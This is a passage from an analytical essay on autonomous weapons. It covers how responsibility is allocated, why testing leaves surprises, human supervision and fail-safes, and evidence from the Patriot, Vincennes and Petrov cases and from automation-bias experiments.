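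The proposal then divides accountability into criminal punishment, compensation, career damage and public disapproval, which don't have to fall on the same person. The weapon's manufacturer might have to compensate the ambulance families while the commander loses a promotion and someone else faces criminal punishment. To find a fair arrangement, we imagine choosing it without knowing what position we will hold in the system (Rawls's "veil of ignorance"). A general who designs the rules might protect generals, but someone who might turn out to be either the general or the young lieutenant in the field would want both to face consequences, along with the contractor and the civilian leadership. That person would not exempt the lieutenant altogether, since the lieutenant's carelessness might also affect them.

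Of all the replies, this one deals best with the case in which everybody was careful. It doesn't depend on finding a hidden fault, and it guarantees that if a weapon kills the wrong people, several of those involved with it will have to explain themselves and will lose something. Liability for defective products already works in a similar way. But the scheme can damage the career of a commander who did everything right. A person behind the veil might accept that for the sake of a system in which everyone is careful, particularly if the rules are known in advance and the penalty is mild, but would find it much harder to accept if the penalty were prison.

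Public disapproval doesn't belong on the list with payments and stopped promotions, because an institution can assign those but can't decide who deserves reproach. Reproaching people means thinking that they did wrong, and the institution's decision doesn't determine whether they did. Assigning responsibility by effectiveness and fairness therefore gives someone a duty to answer and consequences to bear, but doesn't make them blameworthy. A ministry that confuses this duty with blame might find it effective to let the most junior person take the disgrace for a system they barely controlled, a role known as the moral crumple zone.

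None of these replies shows that anyone deserves blame for the ambulance if everyone took proper care. Sparrow and Matthias are right about that case, but it is narrower than either of them suggests, because there is often negligence somewhere, and because people can be at fault for taking a risk even when they can't foresee how it will turn out. The families can't tell whether this is such a case until the people involved, including the testers, have explained their decisions. The duty to answer therefore can't depend on fault, since people need those explanations to find out whether anyone was at fault.

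This also affects who should have the duty. The Naval Academy paper ends with computer simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics and that indirectly influence which equipment the forces buy. The simulations contain no civilians, so they cannot show civilian casualties. Their designers take essentially no responsibility for whether soldiers later have the tools to avoid killing civilians. An inquiry into the ambulance that began with the launch order and worked forward would never reach these consultants, even though they may have had more influence than the commander over whether the munition could tell an ambulance from a tank.

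## Why are surprises certain, and what can a person do about them?

If the simulations had included civilians, and the testers had photographed ambulances in the combination of conditions that fooled the software, the munition would probably not have destroyed that ambulance. It might still have destroyed the next one, in a combination of conditions that nobody had photographed. Testing removes the failures that testers think of or happen to find. Safety researchers such as Woods argue that others always remain, so somebody has to be able to deal with them when they occur.

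### What testing leaves behind

Some of the remaining surprises come from ordinary software errors. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) cites estimates that the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and that rigorous testing can reduce this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's software to about zero, but teams of engineers had to go through some 500,000 lines to do it, and Scharre thinks the method is unworkable for much larger programs.

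Other failures come from combinations of conditions. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The date line's location was well known, but the tests hadn't shown what the software would do there. Testers can't try every combination. A road in wartime has more than twenty conditions, and just twenty that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations.

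Rare failures also become likely if a weapon gets enough chances to fail. Suppose it wrongly attacks in one of every 10,000 encounters with something it should leave alone. A single mission will almost certainly pass without a wrong attack. Over 10,000 independent encounters, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent, and over 50,000 it is more than 99 percent. Scharre, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, concludes that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period in complex systems that are "tightly coupled", where one failure sets off the next before anyone can react. This certainty applies to a fleet over years of use. A simple weapon that a navy uses rarely, and only on empty sea, may well finish its service without an accident.

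A commander can at least weigh a failure rate of one in 10,000. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) worries more about what he calls model surprise, an event that doesn't fit the picture of the world that the system's builders relied on. The muddy ambulance was a model surprise.

Demonstrations make all this easy to overlook. With enough computing power and a tidy enough setting, engineers can demonstrate almost anything. Woods calls the resulting problem Doyle's Catch, after the control theorist John Doyle. *Doyle's catch*, an encyclopedia article on the idea, explains that the real world is "typically far from idealized", so a system needs enough robustness to close the gap between the demonstration and the real thing. A video of a drone hitting a tank on a test range shows that the drone can recognise a tank, but not what it would do about a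 tractor, or a tank whose crew is climbing out with their hands up. The officials who watch the video may also decide whether to buy the drone.

War widens this gap because the enemy is trying to make the weapon fail, whereas everyone who runs a nuclear power plant, Scharre points out, wants it to run safely. An enemy can break into a weapon's software, send it false data, or exploit its predictable behaviour, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. Behavioural hacking may not need a computer. If a munition attacks anything with the outline of a tank, the enemy can build plywood tanks to waste munitions and park them wherever a strike would do the most harm. A good test result doesn't stay reliable, because it gives the enemy a reason to look for whatever the test left out.

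Software that works properly can also go wrong when it interacts with other software. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. American regulators at first traced the crash to an automated sale that took 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours, and to the way high-frequency trading programs responded to it. Researchers have disputed this explanation, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, but most analyses agree that programs reacting to one another made the fall worse. Trading firms keep their algorithms secret from competitors, so nobody could have tested beforehand how the programs would interact. Opposing armies can't test their systems together either, for the same reason. Scharre worries that an armed drone patrolling during a crisis might fire at a legitimate military target and start a war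 its operators didn't intend. Battles have no equivalent of the trading halts that stock exchanges can impose when prices fall too fast.

A weapon that keeps learning after testers have approved it adds another kind of surprise. Ayeza Areej argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that certification shows only that a system met certain requirements under specified conditions at a particular time. If the weapon then updates itself from what its cameras record in combat, the program that attacks is no longer the one the testers examined. The enemy can also use camouflage and decoys to influence what the weapon learns. If each weapon learned separately, inspectors would have to examine every one, and if the weapons shared what they learned, a mistake learned by one would spread to all. Areej notes that the autonomous attacks reported from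 Ukraine in 2026 did not involve learning on the battlefield. A milder version of the problem already arises whenever developers retrain a drone's software on last month's video and send out the new version before anyone has tested it as thoroughly as the old one.

### Can a machine tell when its model is wrong?

Woods describes machines as literal-minded, which is a claim about how software turns sensor data into action. The munition's camera supplies an image, the software assigns it to a class, such as "armoured vehicle", and everything the munition does next depends on that class. A high confidence score means that the image fits the class well compared with the software's other classes, which may not be the right classes for that road. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which image classifiers identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or objects, with more than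 99.6 percent confidence.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show how much harm this can do. An automatic system pushed each aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Given that reading, the system did what its designers intended. It stopped after ten seconds, started again five seconds later, and repeated this cycle for as long as the false reading continued. Boeing had not told the crew of the first flight that the system existed.

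A machine can sometimes notice a mismatch between its model and the world. A comparison with a second sensor would have shown that something was wrong on the 737 MAX. Software can measure how far an image differs from its training images and hold fire if the difference is large, and current AI models can often point out what is odd about a picture. But somebody has to decide which sensors to compare and what counts as different, so nobody can rely on a machine to notice kinds of mismatch that its checks don't cover. Two sensors covered in the same ice will agree, and the muddy ambulance may not have looked odd to the software, because it looked like an ordinary armoured vehicle.

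People miss mismatches too. *Autonomy and Resilience* (Woods, 2017) describes a spacewalk from the International Space Station in July 2013, after which the crew found between half a litre and a litre of water in an astronaut's helmet. Drink bags often leaked, so the crew concluded that this one had. The ground team agreed and told them to use a new bag. The water was coming from the spacesuit, and the astronaut nearly drowned on the next spacewalk the following week. The people involved were experts and had days to think about the leak, but they also had a very tight schedule, and the familiar explanation allowed them to keep to it.

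A Soviet officer did better in 1983, with only minutes to decide. On 26 September, the missile warning system's computer reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov had no better view of the sky than the computer, but he knew what a first strike would be for, which nobody had programmed into the system. A person can use such knowledge even if nobody foresaw that it would matter. The examples of Petrov and the spacewalk don't show how often people actually do so.

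### Graceful extensibility

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility describes how systems behave at the edge of the conditions they can handle. It assumes that resources are always limited and that the world keeps changing. Every system can therefore cope with only a certain range of events, and sooner or later an event will fall outside that range. The performance of a brittle system then collapses, while a system with graceful extensibility extends what it can handle by finding new resources and changing its priorities. After an accident with many casualties, for example, a hospital emergency department might call in staff from home, treat people in corridors and let minor injuries wait. The department works less well than on a normal day, but the badly injured still get treatment.

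A system's capacity to stretch can run out. Woods calls a system saturated when current demands take up everything it could use to respond to new ones. For example, an operator might be supervising fifty munitions over an area where there is fighting when two of them start circling a farm for no obvious reason. While she works out why, she has no attention left for a third. Everything may have looked fine until then, because problems don't become visible until the spare capacity is gone. Woods therefore recommends measuring how much capacity remains compared with what the system may soon need, as well as how well it is doing now.

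He lists three ways in which systems lose the capacity to adapt. Events can move faster than people can respond, for example if munitions began misidentifying vehicles faster than the operator could call them off. Groups can work at cross-purposes, as when one unit hurries its infantry forward while another extends the munitions' search into the same fields. And people can stick with an outdated approach after evidence has emerged against it, as happened with the drink bag. In each case, everyone may be working hard and sensibly at their own task.

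The theory also explains why brittleness often goes unnoticed. According to Woods, in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, systems as designed are more brittle than the people in charge of them realise, but they fail less often than expected because people make up for the shortfalls. A manager who sees a good safety record may therefore credit the machine and cut the staff responsible for the record.

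The evidence for this comes mostly from case studies of hospitals, spaceflight, firefighting and large computer services. They show convincingly that people sometimes save a failing system, but they can't establish how often, because researchers tend to write up cases where something notable happened, and an operator who quietly makes things worse may never appear in the literature. Woods himself limits the claim to some people in some roles. He also applies the theory to biological, cognitive and human systems at every scale, which makes it too general to be much help in judging how useful a particular operator would be with a particular weapon.

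### What a person contributes

Scharre retells an example from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched a weapon that a crew member, the weapons system officer, steered remotely using a camera in its nose. He sent it towards coordinates from the air operations centre. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, he announced that he was ditching the weapon and steered it into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording showed an Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

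The officer had to notice that the situation wasn't what the plan assumed, which required a view of the target and some idea of what should have been there. In other cases, a radio message may be enough. A commander who hears that his infantry is an hour ahead of schedule can work out that it is about to enter the munitions' search area, which no camera on the munitions would show.

He then had to reinterpret the goal. His task was to hit a target at a set of coordinates, and he could have done so, but he took its purpose to be destroying a radar, which gave him no reason to destroy a church. The same distinction between task and purpose matters for a weapon that hunts vehicles to stop an attack. If the attackers withdraw and their trucks come back full of prisoners, the trucks may still fit the target description although there is no longer an attack to stop.

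The officer next had to stop or redirect the weapon. An armed weapon in flight has to come down somewhere, so redirecting it often works better than switching it off. The officer needed a working control, an empty field within reach, and the authority to throw away an expensive weapon without asking permission.

He had no time to call on other resources, but people often do. An operator who is unsure about a vehicle can ask a nearby unit to look at it, send a piloted drone or tell friendly troops to halt. This works only if those resources are available, so fire commanders keep some crews in reserve. By the time they are certain they need more help, it is too late to ask for it.

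Finally, people can change the rules for next time. If nobody had asked where the coordinates in Kosovo came from, another crew might have received the same ones. Woods describes how engineers who run large computer services review every serious failure soon after fixing it and revise how they manage the system, although they expect the next failure to be different. On the evening after a wrong attack, an army could likewise ban a munition from roads that civilians use, weeks before anyone repairs the software.

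The officer did his part within about nine seconds, but he was unusually well placed to respond quickly because he was steering the weapon himself and already watching the screen. Someone who supervises fifty weapons, and last had to intervene two hours earlier, would first have to take control.

### Transferring control

Transfer of control means passing authority over a task from machine to human, or back, during operation. The third of the three replacement laws of robotics from 2009 requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can pass control smoothly to others. Bad transfers, which engineers call "bumpy", have contributed to several accidents.

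On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disengaged. Within eleven seconds the pilots recognized that they had lost the airspeed readings. The aircraft was still at a normal speed and altitude, and there was no emergency. The pilots had full authority over the aircraft, but they misunderstood what it was doing, put it into a stall and never recovered. All 228 people on board died. Scharre blames this partly on poor displays and automation whose workings the pilots couldn't see.

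The crew of the second 737 MAX had a different problem. Following Boeing's new procedure, they switched off the electric motor that the automatic system was using to push the nose down. They then had only a hand wheel, which they couldn't turn because the air pressure on the tail was too great at that speed. When they switched the motor back on, the automatic system started up again.

A person who takes over a weapon needs to know what it is doing and what it will do next. The controls have to be strong enough to undo what the machine has done, and the person needs time to use them. Transferring control is easier if the machine can wait safely. A circling munition can hold fire until its fuel runs low, but a gun that defends a ship against an incoming missile can't wait. When reaction times are that short, it may be right not to let a person override the machine, as with some of the automatic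 protections in aircraft. Designers should work out beforehand which situations call for a transfer, who takes over in each, and what that person should see on the screen. They should also plan the transfer back to the machine, because if an operator diverts a munition from an ambulance and then returns it to automatic mode without changing anything, it may attack the ambulance again.

### The human as fail-safe

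Scharre distinguishes three roles people have when they use a weapon. As essential operators, they do something the weapon needs in order to work, such as steering it. As moral agents, they judge whether an attack is worth the harm it may do. As fail-safes, they change or stop an attack when the weapon begins to fail or circumstances change. The officer over Serbia filled all three roles. A satellite-guided bomb needs no one to steer it, but if it has a radio link and somebody can see the target area, a person can still fill the other two.

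A fail-safe doesn't necessarily prevent the first failure. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 with people in the loop, but Scharre points out that the crews then stopped the batteries from shooting down more. He therefore considers a weapon's damage potential, which is how much damage it could do before somebody corrects it. This depends on the target and surroundings, how fast and how far the weapon can attack, how many munitions it carries, and how long correction takes. It also depends on how many weapons of the same type are in use, because a fault in one is probably in all of them.

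A simple formula, with invented figures for illustration, shows how this adds up:

wrong attacks = weapons sharing a fault × wrong attacks per weapon per hour × hours until stopped

Suppose fifty weapons share a fault that makes each attack a wrong target an average of 0.2 times an hour. If an operator notices and stops them after half an hour, the expected number of wrong attacks is 50 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5. If nobody stops them for three hours, it is 30.

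The number of attacks can't exceed the number of munitions carried. Fifty single-use munitions can make at most fifty attacks, however long they fly, whereas fifty drones with four missiles each could make two hundred. For single-use munitions, the formula also gives too high a figure over long periods, because a munition that has attacked can't attack again. Correcting for this lowers the expected number after three hours from 30 to about 23, but the number after half an hour is still nearly 5.

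In a real surprise, nobody would know the figure of 0.2. But as long as munitions don't run short, a fault that runs six times as long does about six times as much damage, whatever the rate. An army can therefore limit the damage by shortening the time until somebody stops the weapons, even without knowing what will go wrong with them. The calculation makes the operator's job look easier than it is, though. She has to notice the fault, which may take longer than half an hour if the weapons report every target as a tank. She may also stop weapons that are working properly, which could get people on her own side killed.

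Scharre argues that people have another advantage over software because their mistakes differ from one person to the next. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all misjudge the same thing in the same way at once, but thousands of copies of a program may. This argument is persuasive for soldiers who act separately, but less so for people who share a screen, a training course and a schedule. The space station crew and the ground team, for example, all accepted the same wrong explanation.

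Scharre recommends combining human and automated control. His best example is C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at American bases. It tracks the incoming rounds and automatically marks off zones around friendly aircraft where it won't fire. A person still has to confirm that each target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Because a person must approve each target, one mistake doesn't automatically lead to the next. Scharre compares this person to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. His comparison with chess, where teams of humans and computers used to beat either alone, is less helpful because the rules of chess never change during a game, and he admits in a footnote that the human adds nothing when there are only seconds to move.

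### When the link is cut

Everything an operator does during an attack depends on a link to the weapon. On a ship, the crew can walk over to a malfunctioning gun and disable it. A drone several kilometres away needs a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam, so somebody must decide beforehand what the drone will do without one. Scharre describes three options. A fail-safe drone attacks only targets a person has already approved, a fail-dangerous drone may also use limited force to defend itself, and a fail-deadly drone goes on to attack new targets nobody has approved.

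The enemy can take advantage of any of these rules. Jamming a fail-safe drone prevents it from attacking anything new, which is a strong military argument against fail-safe drones. But jamming a fail-deadly drone removes its supervisor, so the enemy decides when nobody is in control of it. Scharre thinks armies can often avoid the choice, because jam-resistant radios work over short distances and a crew in a nearby vehicle could approve targets. He argues against cutting the link on purpose to keep hackers out, which some people favour, because malicious software can still get in during maintenance and nobody could then call the weapon back.

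If there really is no link, people can still rely on limits that they set before launch. HARM, an American radar-seeking missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. At the invented rate of 0.2 wrong attacks an hour, the chance of a wrong attack would be about 1.5 percent for the missile and 39 percent for the Harpy. (The real difference may be greater, since a pilot aims the missile at a known or likely radar.)

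Some limits are more reliable than others when the software is wrong. A timer that makes a munition destroy itself after thirty minutes doesn't depend on the camera, so it works even against faults nobody foresaw. A boundary around the search area works as long as the munition can determine its position, which it may not be able to do if the enemy interferes with satellite navigation. A restriction to certain targets, such as armoured vehicles, is the weakest protection against misidentification, because it relies on the same software that may misidentify the target. All these limits also restrict what the munition can hit. For example, one that destroys itself after thirty minutes will miss a tank that arrives after forty.

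A commander who can't recall his drones can still use other resources. If his infantry is about to enter the search area, he can radio the soldiers to stay back until the drones' time has run out, and he can make sure nobody launches more. If refugees are on the road instead, he probably can't warn them, and only the time limit will protect them.

Defenders of autonomy can reply that the machines could provide the resilience. If a group of drones loses three members, the others can divide up the search area again. A drone with a heat-sensing camera can check what another has identified, and both can hold fire if they disagree. They can do this in a fraction of a second without any link to headquarters. Woods partly agrees. He says engineers can build systems with graceful extensibility that use autonomous capabilities, but he complains that they usually don't.

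Redundancy works only if the machines don't all fail for the same reason. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had thirteen backup generators and a flood wall thirty feet high. In 2011 an earthquake cut off its outside power and caused a tsunami more than forty feet high, which knocked out twelve of the generators. Designers had prepared for an earthquake, a power failure and a flood, but not for an earthquake that caused the other two. Suppose two drones each misidentify one vehicle in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, both will misidentify the same vehicle only once in 10,000 cases. If they run the same software and see the vehicle from the same side, that could rise to once in a hundred, in which case the second drone adds nothing. Different sensors and separately written software would help, but testers can check whether the mistakes are independent only under conditions they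 thought to test.

Even machines that identify every target correctly can confirm one that there is no longer any reason to attack. Designers could program them to stop when they receive a ceasefire signal, for example, but would have to think of every such case in advance. A second machine is therefore better at replacing a person's check of what a vehicle is than a person's judgment of whether there is still a reason to destroy it. But the operator can do neither once the link is cut, and a heat-sensing camera on another drone may then be the ambulance crew's best chance of survival.

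## Do people in fact catch the machine's failures?

An operator who still has a link to her munitions could save the ambulance if she notices it in time. Most of the evidence on whether operators do notice comes from air defence, where armed forces automated early and mistakes lead to formal inquiries. The two best documented mistakes happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet, killing three people.

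### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot finds aircraft and missiles by radar and launches missiles to destroy them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the late 1970s. He explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to misidentify, and in automatic mode its operators have few opportunities to influence an engagement.

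The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first shootdown. Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on the radar screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent out an identification signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

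The inquiry found several ordinary faults behind this. The Tornado's transponder wasn't working, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might fire, and the descending jet met them. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air traffic. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the crew was on its own. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

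The two accounts don't quite agree on who fired the missile. Hawley blames the Army's habit of running the Patriot in automatic mode, while according to the British summary, the crew launched it. Either way, people had a minute to prevent the launch.

Even without seeing the aircraft, a crew in that position has some reason to doubt the screen. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system recognises 99 percent of real anti-radiation missiles and mistakes one friendly aircraft in a thousand for such a missile. If 5,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every missile the enemy launches, the crew will see about five false alarms for each real one, so each alarm has about a one in six chance of being real. But a crew that ignores a real alarm may die. The Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training didn't concentrate on the threats specific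 to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch, so they ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile's own seeker picked up a US Navy F-18 while searching for the ballistic missile.

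The Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft after these two, which Scharre counts in favour of human supervision. Hawley's account makes the correction look less impressive. The first attempt at a safeguard, the standby rule, led directly to the second accident. The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, which more or less removed them from the war. Luckily, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

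The inquiries differed over what had gone wrong. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, a 2004 report on US Central Command's investigation, says the crew followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and traces the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot or the way the Army used it. In the F-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an F-18, since the system had identified it to them as a ballistic missile.

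The Army's board also criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking, and Hawley agrees. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriots fired at Iraqi Scud missiles in automatic mode, the Army was so pleased with the system that it used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper. In 2004 the general in charge of the air defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

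Hawley thinks a badly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automated one, but he is no longer sure what training would be good enough. Crews must stay alert through hours when nothing happens and understand the situation well enough to know when to step in, and people are poor at both. The Army started teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but when Hawley wrote in 2017, crews were still making similar mistakes in tests whenever events departed from the script.

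Hawley has more experience with the Patriot than almost anyone, but the Army ignored his warnings, and most of his evidence is his own observation. He counts two friendly aircraft among eleven engagements, a terrible proportion, but this count leaves out any false tracks on which a crew correctly held fire.

### The Vincennes and Petrov

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as a case of people wrongly distrusting a machine. In its one-sentence account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

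That is probably too simple, because Aegis supplied data and the crew did much of the identifying. But the data were largely right. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, while members of the crew reported a fighter descending towards them. A machine that fired only at descending aircraft would not have fired on the airliner, though one with criteria as broad as the Patriot's might have.

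Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that such accidents should not be blamed on the crew alone, because the way the software was developed set the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriots up to fail. Defence contractors usually design military software in a fixed sequence, from requirements to testing, and users can comment only near the end, when changes would cost too much. Software can meet every requirement and still make important information hard to find in a crisis. Hawley told an interviewer that one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. Soldiers were given the panel anyway because the Army had already paid for it.

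Ding also describes a Patriot failure that a crew could hardly have caught at the time. In the last days of the 1991 war, a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the Patriot's software had made its tracking less accurate the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they assumed that no crew would run the computer for so long without restarting it. The specialists and the people running the system each knew too little about what the other group was doing.

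Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a malfunction when the computer showed five American missiles, is the usual example of a person catching a machine's error. His decision was harder because an attack would not have seemed absurd at the time. As Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, including an American congressman, and the Soviet Union feared retaliation and was on alert.

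Petrov asked how likely such an attack was before he believed the screen, which the Patriot crew had not been trained to do. His choice was easier in one respect, because he wasn't the target of a missile due to arrive in sixty seconds. If he was wrong, though, his country would lose some minutes of warning, which might have been disastrous. His reasoning could also have failed. If the Americans had opened a war with a small strike, or if the satellites had detected only the first five missiles of many, people would now tell his story as a warning against trusting intuition.

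These cases can't show how often supervision works. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the Vincennes and the Patriots alongside two more airliners shot down, over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. Shootdowns like these get studied, but a crew that decides to wait on a false track may leave only a line in a logbook. Petrov's case is an exception, famous because of what was at stake. To estimate how often people catch errors, researchers have to create the errors themselves.

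### What the experiments show

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can cause errors of commission, such as firing at a friendly aircraft because the screen labels it hostile, and errors of omission, such as missing a threat because no alarm sounded. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

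Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested some of this on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which part of the aircraft was hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing tests.

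People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI changed about 20 percent of their answers, those with a moderate background 25 percent, and those with the strongest background 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not enough to see its limits. Describing the AI as extensively tested made people only about two percentage points more likely to change their answers. Doing well in practice mattered more, as people who got every practice picture right later changed 18 percent of their answers on AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for people who got none right.

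But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. It makes sense for someone who can barely do a task to take advice, and the participants had no good way to discover that the advice was wrong half the time. Among people who did badly in practice, about half of the relevant changes made by those with the least background in AI were improvements, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most.

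In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent. In just those easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, and after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

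The cadets also paid more attention to whether the source had been properly tested. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when it had been and 4.6 percent when it hadn't, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

This is encouraging for armies, but it doesn't show that military training was the cause, because people aren't assigned to West Point at random. The cadets were volunteers from that one American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries and had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, but the difference in following bad advice remained after adjustment for this.

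Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that people were much more likely to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice. The 45 percent figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and there was nothing to change. The paper describes the figure as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 702 civilians with five easier rounds each should have had about 1,560 rounds with such advice in total, which is close to the paper's count of 1,592. The cadets' count fits in the same way.

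The experiment tested only errors of commission, over a few minutes. The classic evidence on omissions and long watches is older, and much of it is civilian. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked British servicemen to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computerized monitoring aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and did worse at monitoring than those without it.

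A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. This counts against the hope that better weapons will be easier to supervise. An operator whose system has been right for six months has less reason to check it and less practice at doing so.

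Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It used still pictures, not a fielded targeting system. American forces used one such system, Maven, to speed up targeting in the 2026 war against Iran. The published claims for Maven are mainly about speed. With it, twenty people in an Army corps matched a targeting cell that had relied on more than two thousand support staff during the invasion of Iraq. No published experiment seems to have measured how many bad targets those twenty people catch.

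Even if we knew how often an operator catches the weapon's mistakes, we wouldn't know whether she is worth having, because she may also stop attacks that should go ahead. Suppose a weapon chooses a wrong target once in a hundred attacks, and its operator stops 80 percent of the wrong attacks but also 10 percent of the right ones. In a thousand attacks, she prevents eight wrong ones and 99 right ones. An army could easily accept that if the targets are supply trucks, but not if they are missiles heading for a crewed ship.

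### Certification before use

Some engineers conclude from this record that people should do most of their checking before the weapon leaves the ground. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues for this in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead of the "meaningful human control" over attacks that many campaigners demand, which she considers ill-defined and possibly a red herring. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. The weapon's makers and the military would have to prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than people would in similar circumstances.

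Cummings points out how badly people can do even with full control. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a nearby radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to be there, but a colleague on the same aircraft, who was talking to the F-15s, didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors. Cummings argues that pilots and drone operators who must decide in seconds, under stress and with too much information, don't have meaningful control. A Tomahawk cruise missile is more accurate than a pilot against a well-mapped building, and it doesn't get tired.

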